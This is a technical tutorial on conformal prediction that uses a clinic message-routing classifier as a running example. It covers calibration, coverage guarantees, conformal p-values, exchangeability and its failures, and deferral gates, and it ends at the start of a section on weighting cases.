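# Conformal Prediction: Guaranteed Prediction Sets and Their Use in Deciding When to Defer

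## Why a model might return a set of answers

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a model's output into a set of candidate answers. The set contains the true answer with a probability that the user chooses in advance. The method works with any model, good or bad, and assumes little about the data beyond exchangeability, which means roughly that the order of the cases carries no information. If the answer is a number, such as tomorrow's temperature, the set is an interval. If the answer is a label, the set is a list whose length varies from case to case. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) shows three photographs of a fox squirrel, each harder to recognise than the last, with the set of labels that the method returns for each. Many systems act when the set contains one answer and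 pass the case to a person or a stronger model when it contains several.

### Why a model's probabilities are not chances of being right

Most classifiers already attach a probability to every label, so it may be unclear why anyone would want a set as well. Suppose a clinic uses a classifier to route written messages to one of four departments, numbered 1 to 4. For each message the model computes a raw score $z_k$ for each department. A last step, the softmax, converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

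$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1}+e^{z_2}+e^{z_3}+e^{z_4}}$$

For one message, the result might be 0.90, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01. A reader would naturally conclude that department 1 has a 90% chance of being the right one.

The arithmetic does not support that reading. Doubling every raw score for every message leaves the departments in the same order, so the model makes the same predictions and the same mistakes. Yet its top probability for this message rises from 0.90 to about 0.994. Both versions are right equally often on messages like this one, so at most one of the two probabilities can match that rate.

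The clinic wants a calibrated model. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) give an example in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*: if a model makes 100 predictions, each with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. To measure how far a model falls short, researchers group its predictions by confidence and calculate the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group. The average of these gaps, weighted by group size, is the expected calibration error, which is 0 for a perfectly calibrated model.

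Guo and colleagues found that the image classifiers of their day were overconfident. The average confidence of a 110-layer network was well above its accuracy, while that of a five-layer network of 1990s design was close to its accuracy. They attributed the overconfidence to training, which lowers a penalty that depends on the probability given to the correct label. Once a large network classifies almost all of its training examples correctly, moving the probabilities closer to 1 still lowers the penalty, so training keeps pushing them there. In one run, the error rate on new images fell from 29% to 27% while the penalty on new images got worse. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) cites a proof that logistic regression, a far simpler model, is also overconfident, even with plenty of data and few parameters.

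The error does not always run in one direction, so users cannot learn to correct for it with a standard discount. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that the newest image models were among the best calibrated. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found a later generation underconfident. One of these later models, ConvNeXt, was more accurate than the older Vision Transformer (86.2% of images classified correctly, compared with 81.8%) but had a larger calibration error (0.094, compared with 0.038).

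Language models that answer multiple-choice questions are in the same position as the clinic's classifier. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared the probabilities that six open-weight models gave to the four options of exam questions before and after instruction tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. For the smallest Gemma 3 model tested, tuning together with the chat format raised accuracy from 49% to 58%, but also raised calibration error from 0.06 to 0.42. A second experiment presented an answer as either the model's own or the user's, then elicited the model's confidence in it. Confidence was higher when the answer was presented as the model's own, by an average of 0.16 with one way of asking and 0.27 with another. Whether an answer is correct doesn't depend on who gave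 it, so when the two confidence values differ, at least one must be wrong.

The confidence a model states in words differs from a label probability but has similar faults. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick open problems in geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50% likely to resolve. On the 87 problems that remained after an audit, its stated chances averaged 0.617, but it solved only nine, or 0.103. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of 200 multiple-choice questions, found two models better calibrated than its human tester, but later releases were not always better than earlier ones. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that overconfidence grows as tasks get harder, which makes it difficult to use stated confidence to pick out the hard cases.

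The order of a model's probabilities can be informative even when their values are wrong. In Khaitan and colleagues' study, the model solved four of the 17 problems it rated at 0.75 or above and five of the other 70. The ratio between these success rates is rough, because there were only nine successes and some of the problems shared a method of proof. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) had already made the same point about softmax outputs: a system that decides which cases to leave alone needs a sensible ranking but not accurate probabilities. Conformal prediction goes further by giving a guarantee that depends only on how scores rank against one another, so the scores can come from inaccurate probabilities.

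An alternative to returning a set is to correct the model's probabilities. The simplest method, temperature scaling, divides all the raw scores by one constant fitted on held-out data. It works well on familiar data. Hekler and colleagues report that it cut ConvNeXt's calibration error from 0.094 to 0.016. But on the most heavily corrupted images, it raised the error of another model, EVA, by 0.034. This failure alone is not a reason to prefer conformal prediction, which also relies on held-out cases that resemble the new ones. A better reason is that a conformal set comes with a stated probability of containing the truth, which holds even for small samples, whereas a corrected probability is an improved estimate that usually has no stated limit on how wrong it may be.

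### Sets, gates and the two meanings of "coverage"

A prediction set is the set of candidate answers that a method returns for one input, in place of a single answer. For a message to the clinic it might be {1}, or {1, 2}, or all four departments. Coverage is the probability that the set contains the true answer. The user fixes an error level, written α, which is the chosen probability that the set may miss, and the target coverage is then 1 − α. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, write the aim as

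$$\mathbb{P}\big(Y \in \mathcal{C}(X)\big) \ge 1-\alpha$$

where $X$ is a new input, $Y$ its true answer and $\mathcal{C}(X)$ the set. With α = 0.10, sets should contain the right department for at least 90% of messages, on average.

The method needs a calibration set of labelled cases that were not used to train the model. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest a moderate number, such as 500. From these cases the method computes a cut-off for how badly an answer may fit an input, and for each new input it keeps every answer that meets the cut-off. The clinic could therefore start producing sets using 500 past messages whose correct department it knows, without changing the classifier.

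High coverage alone is easy to get, since a system that always returned all four departments would have 100% coverage but help nobody. A better model can meet the coverage target with smaller sets. Angelopoulos and Bates describe the extreme case in which the scores are random noise. The sets then contain a random selection of labels, large enough to meet the target but not useful.

A set with exactly one answer is a singleton. The clinic could let the classifier route a message when the set is a singleton and otherwise defer, meaning pass the message to a person or another system. The rule that decides whether to act or defer in each case is the gate. It could instead check whether the top probability exceeds a threshold. Such rules are much older than neural networks. *SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) traces the "reject option" to work by Chow in 1957.

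Two numbers describe how a gate performs. The acceptance rate is the share of cases on which the system acts, and the selective risk is the error rate among those cases. If 1,000 messages arrive, the gate lets the classifier route 600 of them, and 30 of the 600 go to the wrong department, then the acceptance rate is 60% and the selective risk is 30/600, or 5%. The 400 deferred messages do not enter the second figure at all. In symbols, let $g(X)$ be 1 when the system acts and 0 when it defers, and let $\hat{Y}$ be the answer it acts on:

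$$\text{acceptance rate} = \mathbb{P}\big(g(X)=1\big), \qquad \text{selective risk} = \mathbb{P}\big(\hat{Y} \ne Y \mid g(X)=1\big)$$

Requiring a model to be more confident before it answers usually lowers both the share of cases it answers and its error rate on them. How strict to be depends on the harm a mistake would do compared with the time a person would spend on the case, which is often hard to quantify. Geifman and El-Yaniv give the example of a self-driving car that hands control back to its driver.

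Consider three messages and the probabilities that the classifier gives to the four departments. Message A is the one from the earlier example.

| Input | Department 1 | Department 2 | Department 3 | Department 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| C | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.22 |

Department 1 ranks first for all three messages, so a system that reported only its best answer would send them all there without flagging any of them. A useful gate should treat the messages differently.

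Research on selective classification, the field that studies gates of this kind, uses "coverage" differently, to mean the acceptance rate. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) follows this usage, and the "target coverage" in *SelectiveNet* is the share of cases that the network is supposed to answer. When Geifman and El-Yaniv reported in 2017 that they could guarantee a 2% error on the ImageNet photographs at almost 60% coverage, they meant that their network answered almost 60% of the images. (An answer counted as correct if the true label was among the network's five best guesses.) In conformal prediction, 60% coverage would mean that the sets miss the true label four times in ten. A selective classifier accepts lower coverage to reduce errors, whereas lower coverage in conformal prediction means more misses. Using a separate name for the acceptance rate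 reserves "coverage" for the sets.

The two usages correspond to different questions. The first is how often the set contains the truth, counted over all inputs, including those that end up with a person. The second is how often the system is right when it acts, counted only over the inputs it handles itself. This rate is one minus the selective risk. Conformal prediction in its basic form addresses only the first question. If a clinic sets α = 0.10 and lets the classifier route every singleton, the guarantee about its sets does not ensure that 90% of the routed messages reach the right department, because the misses may not be spread evenly between singletons and longer sets. Angelopoulos and Bates treat accuracy on the accepted cases as a separate target and control it with a different procedure.

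### Origins

The mathematics behind conformal prediction is older than machine learning. Angelopoulos and colleagues connect the method to tolerance regions, which the statistician Wilks wrote about in 1941 and 1942. A tolerance region is a range, computed from a sample, that should contain a stated share of the population. Work on these regions used the ranks of the observations much as conformal prediction uses the ranks of its scores.

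Conformal prediction also grew out of the theory of random sequences. Vladimir Vovk studied this theory in Moscow under Andrey Kolmogorov, who wanted to define precisely when a finite sequence looks typical and when one of its members stands out. Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and Vladimir Vapnik published the earliest form of conformal prediction in 1998. It requires a lot of computation because it refits the model for every candidate answer to every new case. In 2002 Harris Papadopoulos, working with Vovk, Gammerman and Kostas Proedrou, introduced the split version, which trains the model once and sets the cut-off on separate data. This version made the method practical for large models and is now the most widely used. According to Angelopoulos and Bates, Glenn Shafer coined the name "conformal predictor" in December 2003, while he and Vovk were writing the first book on the subject.

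For about a decade, this group and its collaborators did most of the work on conformal prediction. Jing Lei, Larry Wasserman and their colleagues then introduced it to a wide audience of statisticians in the United States, and machine-learning researchers adopted it to attach guarantees to neural networks they could not analyse directly. On the night of the 2020 presidential election, the Washington Post used it to estimate how many Democratic and Republican votes were still outstanding.

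## How the sets are built and why they contain the truth

Besides a finished model and a calibration set, the split version of conformal prediction needs a nonconformity score, which is a number that measures how badly a candidate answer fits an input. For a classifier, a simple score is one minus the probability that the model gives to the label:

$$s(x,y) = 1-\hat{p}(y \mid x)$$

If the clinic's classifier gives a message's true department a probability of 0.97, the score is 0.03. If it gives the true department only 0.09, the score is 0.91, and the model was badly wrong about that message.

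### The split procedure on 19 messages

The procedure has four steps.

1. Train the classifier on one batch of messages, then leave it unchanged.
2. Run it on the $n$ calibration messages and compute the score of each one's true department. Call these scores $S_1, \dots, S_n$.
3. Sort the scores and take the $k$-th smallest as the cut-off $\hat{q}$, where $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$. The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
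4. For a new message, score every department and keep each one whose score is no higher than $\hat{q}$.

Suppose the clinic has only 19 calibration messages, which is too few for real use but few enough to print. In increasing order, their scores are:

0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.18, 0.21, 0.25, 0.29, 0.34, 0.40, 0.47, 0.55, 0.63, 0.72, 0.91

With α = 0.1, $k$ is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the cut-off is the 18th smallest score, 0.72. A department therefore stays in the set if the classifier gives it a probability of at least 0.28.

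For message A, the classifier gave department 1 a probability of 0.90 and no other department more than 0.06, so the set is {1}. For message B, departments 1 and 2 had 0.48 and 0.40. Both exceed the 0.28 threshold, so the set is {1, 2}. The most probable department for message C had only 0.27, so the set is empty.

The same steps work for numerical answers, with the size of the prediction error as the score. Suppose the clinic predicts how many minutes a reply will take, and the 18th smallest error on 19 past messages was 12 minutes. A prediction of 40 minutes then becomes the interval from 28 to 52 minutes.

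### Why the true label is usually in the set

Let $S_{n+1}$ be the score of the new message's true department. This score has a definite value, but the clinic cannot compute it without knowing the true department. The set contains the true department exactly when $S_{n+1} \le \hat{q}$, so coverage is the probability that a new score is at or below the 18th smallest of 19 old ones.

We can rank all 20 scores from lowest to highest, assuming for now that no two are equal. If the new score is below the 18th-lowest old score, at most 17 old scores are below it, so its rank is at most 18. If it is above the 18th-lowest old score, at least 18 old scores are below it, so its rank is 19 or 20. The true department is therefore in the set exactly when the new score is among the lowest 18.

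Exchangeability enters at this point and nowhere else. A sequence of cases is exchangeable if its joint distribution stays the same under any reordering, as it does when someone draws the cases at random from one large pile. The classifier and the scoring rule were fixed beforehand, so if the 20 messages are exchangeable, their scores are too. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20, and

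$$\mathbb{P}\big(Y_{n+1} \in \mathcal{C}(X_{n+1})\big) = \mathbb{P}\big(\text{rank of } S_{n+1} \le k\big) = \frac{k}{n+1} = \frac{\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil}{n+1} \ge 1-\alpha$$

For the clinic this is 18/20, or 90%. Ties can only raise the figure, because a label whose score equals the cut-off stays in the set.

The "+1" in the formula for $k$ is there because the new message takes a place in the ranking too. With 20 calibration messages instead of 19, a natural rule would use the 18th smallest score, because 18 is 90% of 20. But there are now 21 scores in all, and the chance that the new one ranks among the lowest 18 is only 18/21, or 85.7%. The correct formula gives $k = \lceil 18.9 \rceil = 19$ and coverage of 19/21, or 90.5%. (With 19 messages both rules happen to pick the 18th score, since 17.1 also rounds up to 18.)

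Angelopoulos and colleagues derive the same correction from an estimate of the error rate. The cut-off is the smallest value for which

$$\frac{(\text{number of calibration scores above the cut-off}) + 1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

In effect, the clinic counts the unseen message as a miss in advance. With 19 calibration messages and α = 0.1, this allows one miss in the calibration set, the message that scored 0.91.

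The proof also shows why the classifier must not train on the calibration messages. A large network can nearly memorise its training cases, so its scores on them would be lower than its scores on new messages. A new message's score would then tend to rank near the top, and the sets would omit the correct label too often even if the messages arrived in random order. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the guarantee holds if the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable once the training data are fixed. Messages from another year or another hospital may not meet even this condition.

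The argument does not depend on the classifier's accuracy. A worse classifier gives the true departments lower probabilities, which raises the calibration scores and therefore the cut-off. Suppose the 18th smallest score had been 0.95. The clinic would then keep every department with a probability of at least 0.05, and messages A, B and C would get sets of two, three and four departments. Coverage would still be 90%, but the sets would be much less useful for routing.

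Because only ranks matter, any change to the score that preserves its order leaves the sets unchanged. The clinic could use $1/\hat{p}$ or $-\log \hat{p}$ in place of $1-\hat{p}$ and get identical results. Doubling the classifier's raw scores, which inflated its confidence in the earlier example, may change the sets because it doesn't always preserve the order across messages. Suppose the true departments of two messages both have a probability of 0.5, so their scores are equal. If one other department holds all the remaining probability, doubling leaves the true department at 0.5. If three others share it equally, doubling raises the true department to 0.75, and the two scores now differ. The guarantee still holds as long as the clinic recomputes the cut-off.

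Coverage also has an upper limit. If the scores have no ties,

$$1-\alpha \;\le\; \mathbb{P}\big(Y_{n+1} \in \mathcal{C}(X_{n+1})\big) \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$$

With 500 calibration messages, coverage can exceed the target by at most 0.2 percentage points, although ties between scores can push it higher. For example, a classifier that gave all four departments 0.25 for every message would produce only scores of 0.75, so every set would contain all four departments and coverage would be 100%. The general bound in Angelopoulos and colleagues' book therefore adds the probability that the new score equals one of the old ones. A randomised version of the method removes the problem. Neither bound limits the size of the sets.

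### How much depends on the calibration set

The 90% is an average over the random draws of both the calibration messages and the new message. In practice, a clinic draws its calibration set once and may use the same cut-off for thousands of messages. Once the cut-off is fixed at 0.72, coverage is fixed too, at the share of all future messages whose true department scores 0.72 or less. A different 19 calibration messages might have put the cut-off at 0.55, which would lower coverage, or at 0.85, which would raise it.

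Vovk worked out how this number varies from one calibration set to another. His result needs a stronger condition than exchangeability, which is that the cases are independent draws from one distribution. If the scores also have no ties, then

$$\mathbb{P}\big(Y_{n+1} \in \mathcal{C}(X_{n+1}) \,\big|\, \text{calibration set}\big) \sim \text{Beta}(k,\; n+1-k)$$

The Beta distributions are a family of distributions on the interval from 0 to 1. One of them appears here because the coverage can be written in terms of uniform random numbers. For each of the $n$ calibration scores, some share of the whole population scores no higher. These shares behave like uniform random numbers between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of the original scores. The coverage is the $k$-th smallest share, so it follows the Beta distribution with parameters $k$ and $n+1-k$.

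If $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$ is a whole number, the mean is $1-\alpha$ and the variance is $\alpha(1-\alpha)/(n+2)$. At α = 0.1 this gives:

| Calibration cases | Distribution of coverage | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | Beta(18, 2) | 90% | 6.5 points |
| 999 | Beta(900, 100) | 90% | 0.95 points |

With 19 messages, the clinic has a 42% chance of coverage below 90% and about an 8% chance of coverage below 80%, and it would not know if either had happened. The spread in coverage shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of cases, so halving it takes about four times as many. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 calibration cases for most purposes, which typically gives coverage between 88% and 92%.

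A clinic that wants more certainty can require coverage of at least 90% for all but, say, 5% of the calibration sets it might have drawn. Angelopoulos and colleagues achieve this by running the same procedure with a stricter error level. Nineteen messages are too few, because even with the highest score as the cut-off, the chance of coverage below 90% is $0.9^{19}$, or 13.5%. At least 29 are needed, again with the highest score as the cut-off. With 999 messages, the cut-off only has to move from the 900th score to around the 915th.

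Because of this variation, a coverage of 88.5% after calibration on 1,000 messages is well within the normal range and does not point to a bug. Angelopoulos and Bates advise testing the software by computing all the scores once, shuffling them many times into a calibration part and a validation part, and checking that the average coverage over these splits is close to $1-\alpha$.

### Full conformal prediction

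The split version has a cost, because the model cannot learn from the cases that the user sets aside for calibration. A clinic with 1,000 labelled messages might train on 500 and calibrate on 500. Full conformal prediction, the original form of the method, uses all 1,000 for both purposes. To do so, it has to treat the new message in the same way as the old ones. For each candidate department $y$, the clinic would

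1. add the new message to the training data with $y$ as its label,
2. train the classifier on all $n+1$ messages,
3. score all $n+1$ messages with this classifier, and
4. keep $y$ if the new message's score is no higher than the $k$-th smallest of the other $n$ scores.

The classifier is now trained on every message it scores, so memorisation lowers the new score as well as the old ones. When $y$ is the true department, the $n+1$ labelled messages are exchangeable and the argument from ranks still holds. If $y$ is a wrong department, the classifier trains on a false label and the scores may be odd, but this doesn't affect coverage, which depends only on whether the true department stays in the set.

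The full version trains a new model for each candidate answer to each new case, so a clinic with four departments and 1,000 new messages a day would train 4,000 classifiers daily. If the answer is a number, the list of candidates is infinite, though Angelopoulos and colleagues describe shortcuts for linear regression and a few other cases. They treat the split version as a special case of the full one, in which the score depends on a model trained earlier without the $n+1$ cases at hand.

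Full conformal prediction also requires that training and scoring not depend on the order of the cases, a condition the split version meets automatically. For example, an artificial scoring rule could give 1 to the last case in the data and 0 to all the others. The new message is always last, so every candidate gets the highest score. If $k \le n$, the set is then always empty and coverage is zero, even for exchangeable data.

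### The same sets from p-values

A conformal p-value expresses the position of a candidate's score as a fraction. It is the share of scores, counting the candidate's own, that are at least as high as the candidate's:

$$p^y = \frac{1+\#\{i \le n : S_i^y \ge S_{n+1}^y\}}{n+1}$$

Here $S_i^y$ is the score of case $i$ when the new input is given the label $y$. In the split version, the calibration scores are the same for every $y$. The prediction set contains every label whose p-value exceeds α. This is the same set as before, because $p^y > \alpha$ holds exactly when fewer than $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$ of the calibration scores are strictly below the candidate's score, which is also the condition for the candidate's score to be at or below the cut-off.

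For message B, department 2 has a score of 0.60. Three of the 19 calibration scores are at least that high (0.63, 0.72 and 0.91), so its p-value is (1 + 3)/20 = 0.20. The p-values for all three messages are:

| Message | Department 1 | Department 2 | Department 3 | Department 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

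At α = 0.1, the table gives {1} for message A, {1, 2} for B and the empty set for C, as before. The same table also gives the sets for every other error level. At α = 0.05, the set is {1} for A, {1, 2} for B and all four departments for C. At α = 0.2, it is {1} for both A and B, and empty for C.

Exchangeability guarantees that the p-value of the true label is at or below α with probability at most α. A p-value is not the probability that a label is correct. Those probabilities would add up to 1 across the four labels, whereas the p-values add up to 0.90 for message A and 0.40 for message C.

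The table also shows how the number of calibration cases limits the choice of α. No p-value can be lower than $1/(n+1)$, which is 0.05 for 19 messages, so with any α below 0.05, every department would stay in every set. To rule out any department at α = 0.01, the clinic needs at least 99 calibration messages.

### Conformal prediction as a test of exchangeability

The term "p-value" comes from hypothesis testing, where a low value counts as evidence against a hypothesis. The usual account is that $p^y$ tests the hypothesis that the new label equals $y$. In classical statistics, however, a hypothesis is a claim about the distribution that produced the data. Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, therefore test whether all $n+1$ cases, including the new one with $y$ filled in, came from an exchangeable distribution.

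The standard test of exchangeability is a permutation test. The statistician chooses a statistic and computes it for every possible order of the data, including the actual one. If the data are exchangeable, all these orders are equally likely. The p-value is the share of orders in which the statistic is at least as large as in the actual order, and the test rejects exchangeability if this share is α or less. In conformal prediction, the statistic is the score of whichever case comes last in the order.

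The clinic's 20 messages have about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ possible orders. If the scoring does not depend on order, the statistic takes only 20 values, one for each message that could stand last, and the share reduces to the conformal p-value. A conformal set is the list of labels for which the test fails to reject exchangeability. When the clinic fills in the true department, the hypothesis is true, and a valid test rejects it with probability at most α. Guaranteeing coverage is therefore the same as controlling false rejections, or type I errors.

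Tibshirani and colleagues point out that the permutation test is valid for any statistic, so full conformal prediction needs the condition on order only to save computation. Under the artificial rule that scored the last case 1 and the rest 0, the last case scores 1 in every possible order. The actual order is therefore not unusual, and the full permutation p-value is 1. Every label stays in the set, so the rule no longer breaks the guarantee, although it is useless.

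### Universality

Tibshirani and colleagues use the link with testing to derive a known result, the universality of conformal prediction. Any method whose sets have at least $1-\alpha$ coverage for every exchangeable distribution is a conformal method for some choice of score. If the sets don't depend on the order of the calibration cases, neither does the score.

To prove this, take any 20 labelled messages and put them in random order. The shuffled messages are exchangeable, so the method's guarantee still applies. With α = 0.1, the method can miss the last message's label in at most 10% of the orders. Now define a test statistic that is 1 for orders in which the method misses and 0 for the others. If the method misses in the actual order, the permutation p-value is the share of orders with a miss, which is at most 0.1, so the test rejects. If the method does not miss, every order has a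 statistic of at least 0, so the p-value is 1 and the test does not reject. The permutation test therefore excludes exactly the labels that the original method excludes.

So a designer who wants this guarantee without further assumptions loses nothing by using conformal prediction, and only has to choose a score. Stronger assumptions allow other methods. For example, the textbook prediction interval for linear regression assumes normally distributed errors with constant variance. If that assumption holds, the interval has exactly the stated coverage for every input. No method valid for all distributions can achieve this with useful sets.

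The result also requires validity under every exchangeable distribution, which is a stronger condition than validity for independent draws. Tibshirani and colleagues use a pair of coin tosses to show that the key step of their proof fails for independent draws alone. The problem appears with a simple rule that predicts a coin's second toss from its first, without knowing the coin's bias. After tails, the rule predicts {tails}, and after heads it predicts {heads, tails}. It misses only when tails comes first and heads second. If the chance of heads is $h$, this happens with probability $h(1-h)$, which is at most 1/4, so the rule has at least 75% coverage for every coin.

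Yet the rule is not a conformal method at α = 0.25. With a single calibration case, the lowest possible p-value is 1/2, which exceeds α, so a conformal set would always contain both outcomes. The rule fails for some exchangeable data. If someone shuffles one red and one black card and deals both, with red counting as heads, the second card always differs from the first, and the rule misses half the time.

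### Optimality

The size of the sets has a counterpart in testing as well. When a wrong department stays in the set, the test has failed to reject a false hypothesis, which is a type II error. Suppose someone labels each new message with a department picked at random, ignoring its content. If there are $K$ departments, then

$$\text{average set size} = K \times \mathbb{P}(\text{the test does not reject the random label})$$

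If the clinic's sets contain 1.5 departments on average, a label chosen at random from the four passes the test with probability 1.5/4, or 37.5%. The smallest sets therefore come from the test that rejects random labels most often while rejecting true labels at most a fraction α of the time.

Neyman and Pearson solved problems of this form in 1933. The best test compares how likely the data are under the alternative with how likely they are under the hypothesis, and rejects when the ratio is high. Take 20 labelled messages and consider which one stands last. Under exchangeability, each has a chance of 1/20. Now suppose that 19 messages carry their natural labels and the last one carries a random label. A message whose label suits its content badly is then more likely to be the last one. To be exact, its chance of being last is proportional to $1/p(y \mid x)$, where $p(y \mid x)$ is the true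 probability of the label given the content. The optimal score is therefore

$$s(x,y) = \frac{1}{p(y \mid x)}$$

Conformal prediction with this score has the smallest possible average set size among methods that guarantee $1-\alpha$ coverage over exchangeable distributions. This holds for independent draws from any given distribution and for any number of calibration cases, but it requires breaking ties at random. Tibshirani and colleagues don't claim the result is new, and they credit versions of it for limited data to Hoff and to Koning and van Meer. Many earlier papers had reached the same score in the limit of unlimited data.

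The clinic can't use the optimal score $1/p$ directly because nobody knows the true probability $p$. But $1/p$ ranks labels in the same order as $1-p$, and the clinic's score, $1-\hat{p}$, replaces $p$ with the classifier's estimate. The clinic's score therefore approximates the optimal one, and its sets get closer to the smallest average size as the classifier's estimates get closer to the true probabilities.

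Users should sometimes accept a larger average set size in exchange for more even coverage. Angelopoulos and Bates warn that using one minus the probability as the score tends to give too little coverage for hard groups of cases and too much for easy ones. Tibshirani and colleagues found the same trade-off with numerical answers. They simulated 500 cases in which the noise grew with the input, and gave the scoring rules the true average and the true noise level. A common score, the prediction error divided by the noise level, produced intervals about 12.5% wider on average than the optimal score did. The optimal score saved most of that width where the noise was high, so its intervals missed more often there.

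## Exchangeability and what happens when it fails

The coverage proof relied on exchangeability to make every rank equally likely for the new score. In the definition that Kuchibhotla (2020), in *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests*, uses, the random variables $W_1, \dots, W_n$ are exchangeable if

$$(W_1, \dots, W_n) \overset{d}{=} (W_{\pi(1)}, \dots, W_{\pi(n)}) \quad \text{for every permutation } \pi$$

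where $\overset{d}{=}$ means that the two sides have the same joint distribution. For the clinic, $W_i$ is the $i$-th message together with its correct department. If the messages are exchangeable, someone who has all 20 of them but doesn't know their order can only guess which one came last.

### Exchangeable but not independent

Independent draws from a single distribution are always exchangeable, but exchangeable cases need not be independent. Suppose a folder holds ten messages, three of them for department 1, and a clerk draws two without putting the first one back. The first is for department 1 with probability 3/10. If it is, the second is for department 1 with probability 2/9, and otherwise with probability 3/9, so the draws are dependent. Yet both orders of a mixed pair have the same probability:

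$$\underbrace{\tfrac{3}{10} \times \tfrac{7}{9}}_{\text{department 1, then another}} = \tfrac{7}{30} = \underbrace{\tfrac{7}{10} \times \tfrac{3}{9}}_{\text{another, then department 1}}$$

The guarantee also holds when a clinic splits a fixed archive at random into calibration messages and test messages, even though the messages are not independent.

Dependence can also come from a shared influence. Kuchibhotla gives the example of adding the same random amount to each of several independent draws. Similarly, if a faulty scanner blurs a whole batch of letters to the same unknown degree, their scores rise together but remain exchangeable, as long as the calibration letters and the new one belong to the same batch. De Finetti proved that the cases in any infinite exchangeable sequence are independent draws from one distribution, given some shared random influence. Finite exchangeable sequences,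 such as the messages in the folder, need not have this structure.

Cases can all have the same distribution without being exchangeable. If someone tosses a fair coin and writes the result down twice, then tosses it again and writes the new result down once, each of the three entries is heads with probability 1/2. But the first and second entries always match, while the first and third match only half the time, so swapping the second and third changes the joint distribution.

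### How real data break the assumption

Time series have the same defect as the coin records, because neighbouring observations resemble each other more than distant ones do, and many series also drift. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, measured the effect on records of electricity transfers between two Australian states from 1996 to 1999. With a 90% target, full conformal prediction had 85.2% coverage. When they shuffled the same records and repeated the experiment, coverage was 89.9%. Only the order had changed, so it must account for the loss. The intervals missed too often in the middle of the period, when the transfers were noisier. If noise falls over time, the intervals tend to be too wide.

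Dependence between inputs does less harm if the model accounts for it, because the proof concerns the scores rather than the raw data. Barber and colleagues give a linear regression example in which the inputs form a time series but the errors around the regression line are independent. In this case, with enough data, swapping two cases hardly changes the distribution of the scores.

A different problem arises when the patient population changes. A clinic might calibrate on messages from adults and then open a children's ward. Barber and colleagues tested something similar with the 2020 presidential election, where counties report their votes in an order that depends partly on their time zone. When they used 1,119 counties in the Eastern time zone to predict changes in the Democratic vote in the other 1,957, ordinary conformal prediction had only 74.3% coverage.

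The mix of messages may change, or the correct department for a given message may change, for example if the clinic moves repeat prescriptions from department 2 to department 3. The clinic can sometimes correct for a new mix without new labels, but it needs new labels to correct for the new prescription rule, because the messages look the same as before.

An adversary can do more damage than a change in population, because an adversary can choose inputs based on their scores. If someone sends the clinic only messages whose true department scores above the cut-off of 0.72, coverage on those messages is zero, whatever α the clinic chose, and the prediction sets may still be small. Much less extreme adversarial inputs can also make a model less accurate. In an experiment in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026), a classifier that sorted prompts into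 one safe and 13 risky categories was right on 79% of ordinary prompts but only 59% of adversarially rewritten ones.

The clinic can also break exchangeability by using the calibration cases to tune the score. Suppose it predicts the time to a reply as the average of the 19 calibration times, and scores each case by its distance from that average. The new case's score then tends to be higher than the calibration scores, because the average was computed from the calibration times and not from the new one. If the times are independent with variance $\sigma^2$, the signed distance from the average has variance $\tfrac{18}{19}\sigma^2$ for a calibration case and $\tfrac{20}{19}\sigma^2$ for the new case.

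The effect is small with a single tuned number, but it can be large if the clinic tries many scoring rules and keeps the one with the lowest cut-off. To avoid the problem, the clinic can compute the average from other messages, as in split conformal prediction, or include the new case in the average, as in full conformal prediction. Kuchibhotla's examples include both methods.

### A gate that learns only from deferred cases

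Using a gate creates a subtler problem. A person reads each message the clinic defers and records the correct department, but often nobody checks the messages the classifier routes. If the clinic later recalibrates on its recently labelled messages, it will be using only messages that the gate deferred.

Suppose 60 of every 100 messages are easy and the gate routes them all, while the other 40 are hard and the gate defers them all. The original cut-off gave 90% coverage, and all ten misses per 100 messages were hard ones. Recalibrating on hard messages alone cuts the misses among them from ten in 40 to four in 40. If nothing else changes, coverage over all messages rises to 96%, and the sets become larger than the 90% target requires.

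Now suppose a new style of letter makes the classifier confidently misroute one in six of the easy messages. That adds ten misses per 100 messages, so overall coverage falls to 86%. Coverage on the deferred messages is still 90%. Collecting more of them would make the clinic's estimate more precise but no closer to 86%, because none of the new mistakes are among them.

There is also a feedback loop, because the labels the clinic has collected determine the cut-off, which determines which labels it collects next. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) discusses a related problem, feedback covariate shift, in which the distribution of new inputs depends on the data already collected. In standard covariate shift, that distribution is fixed beforehand.

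### Weighting cases by how common they are now

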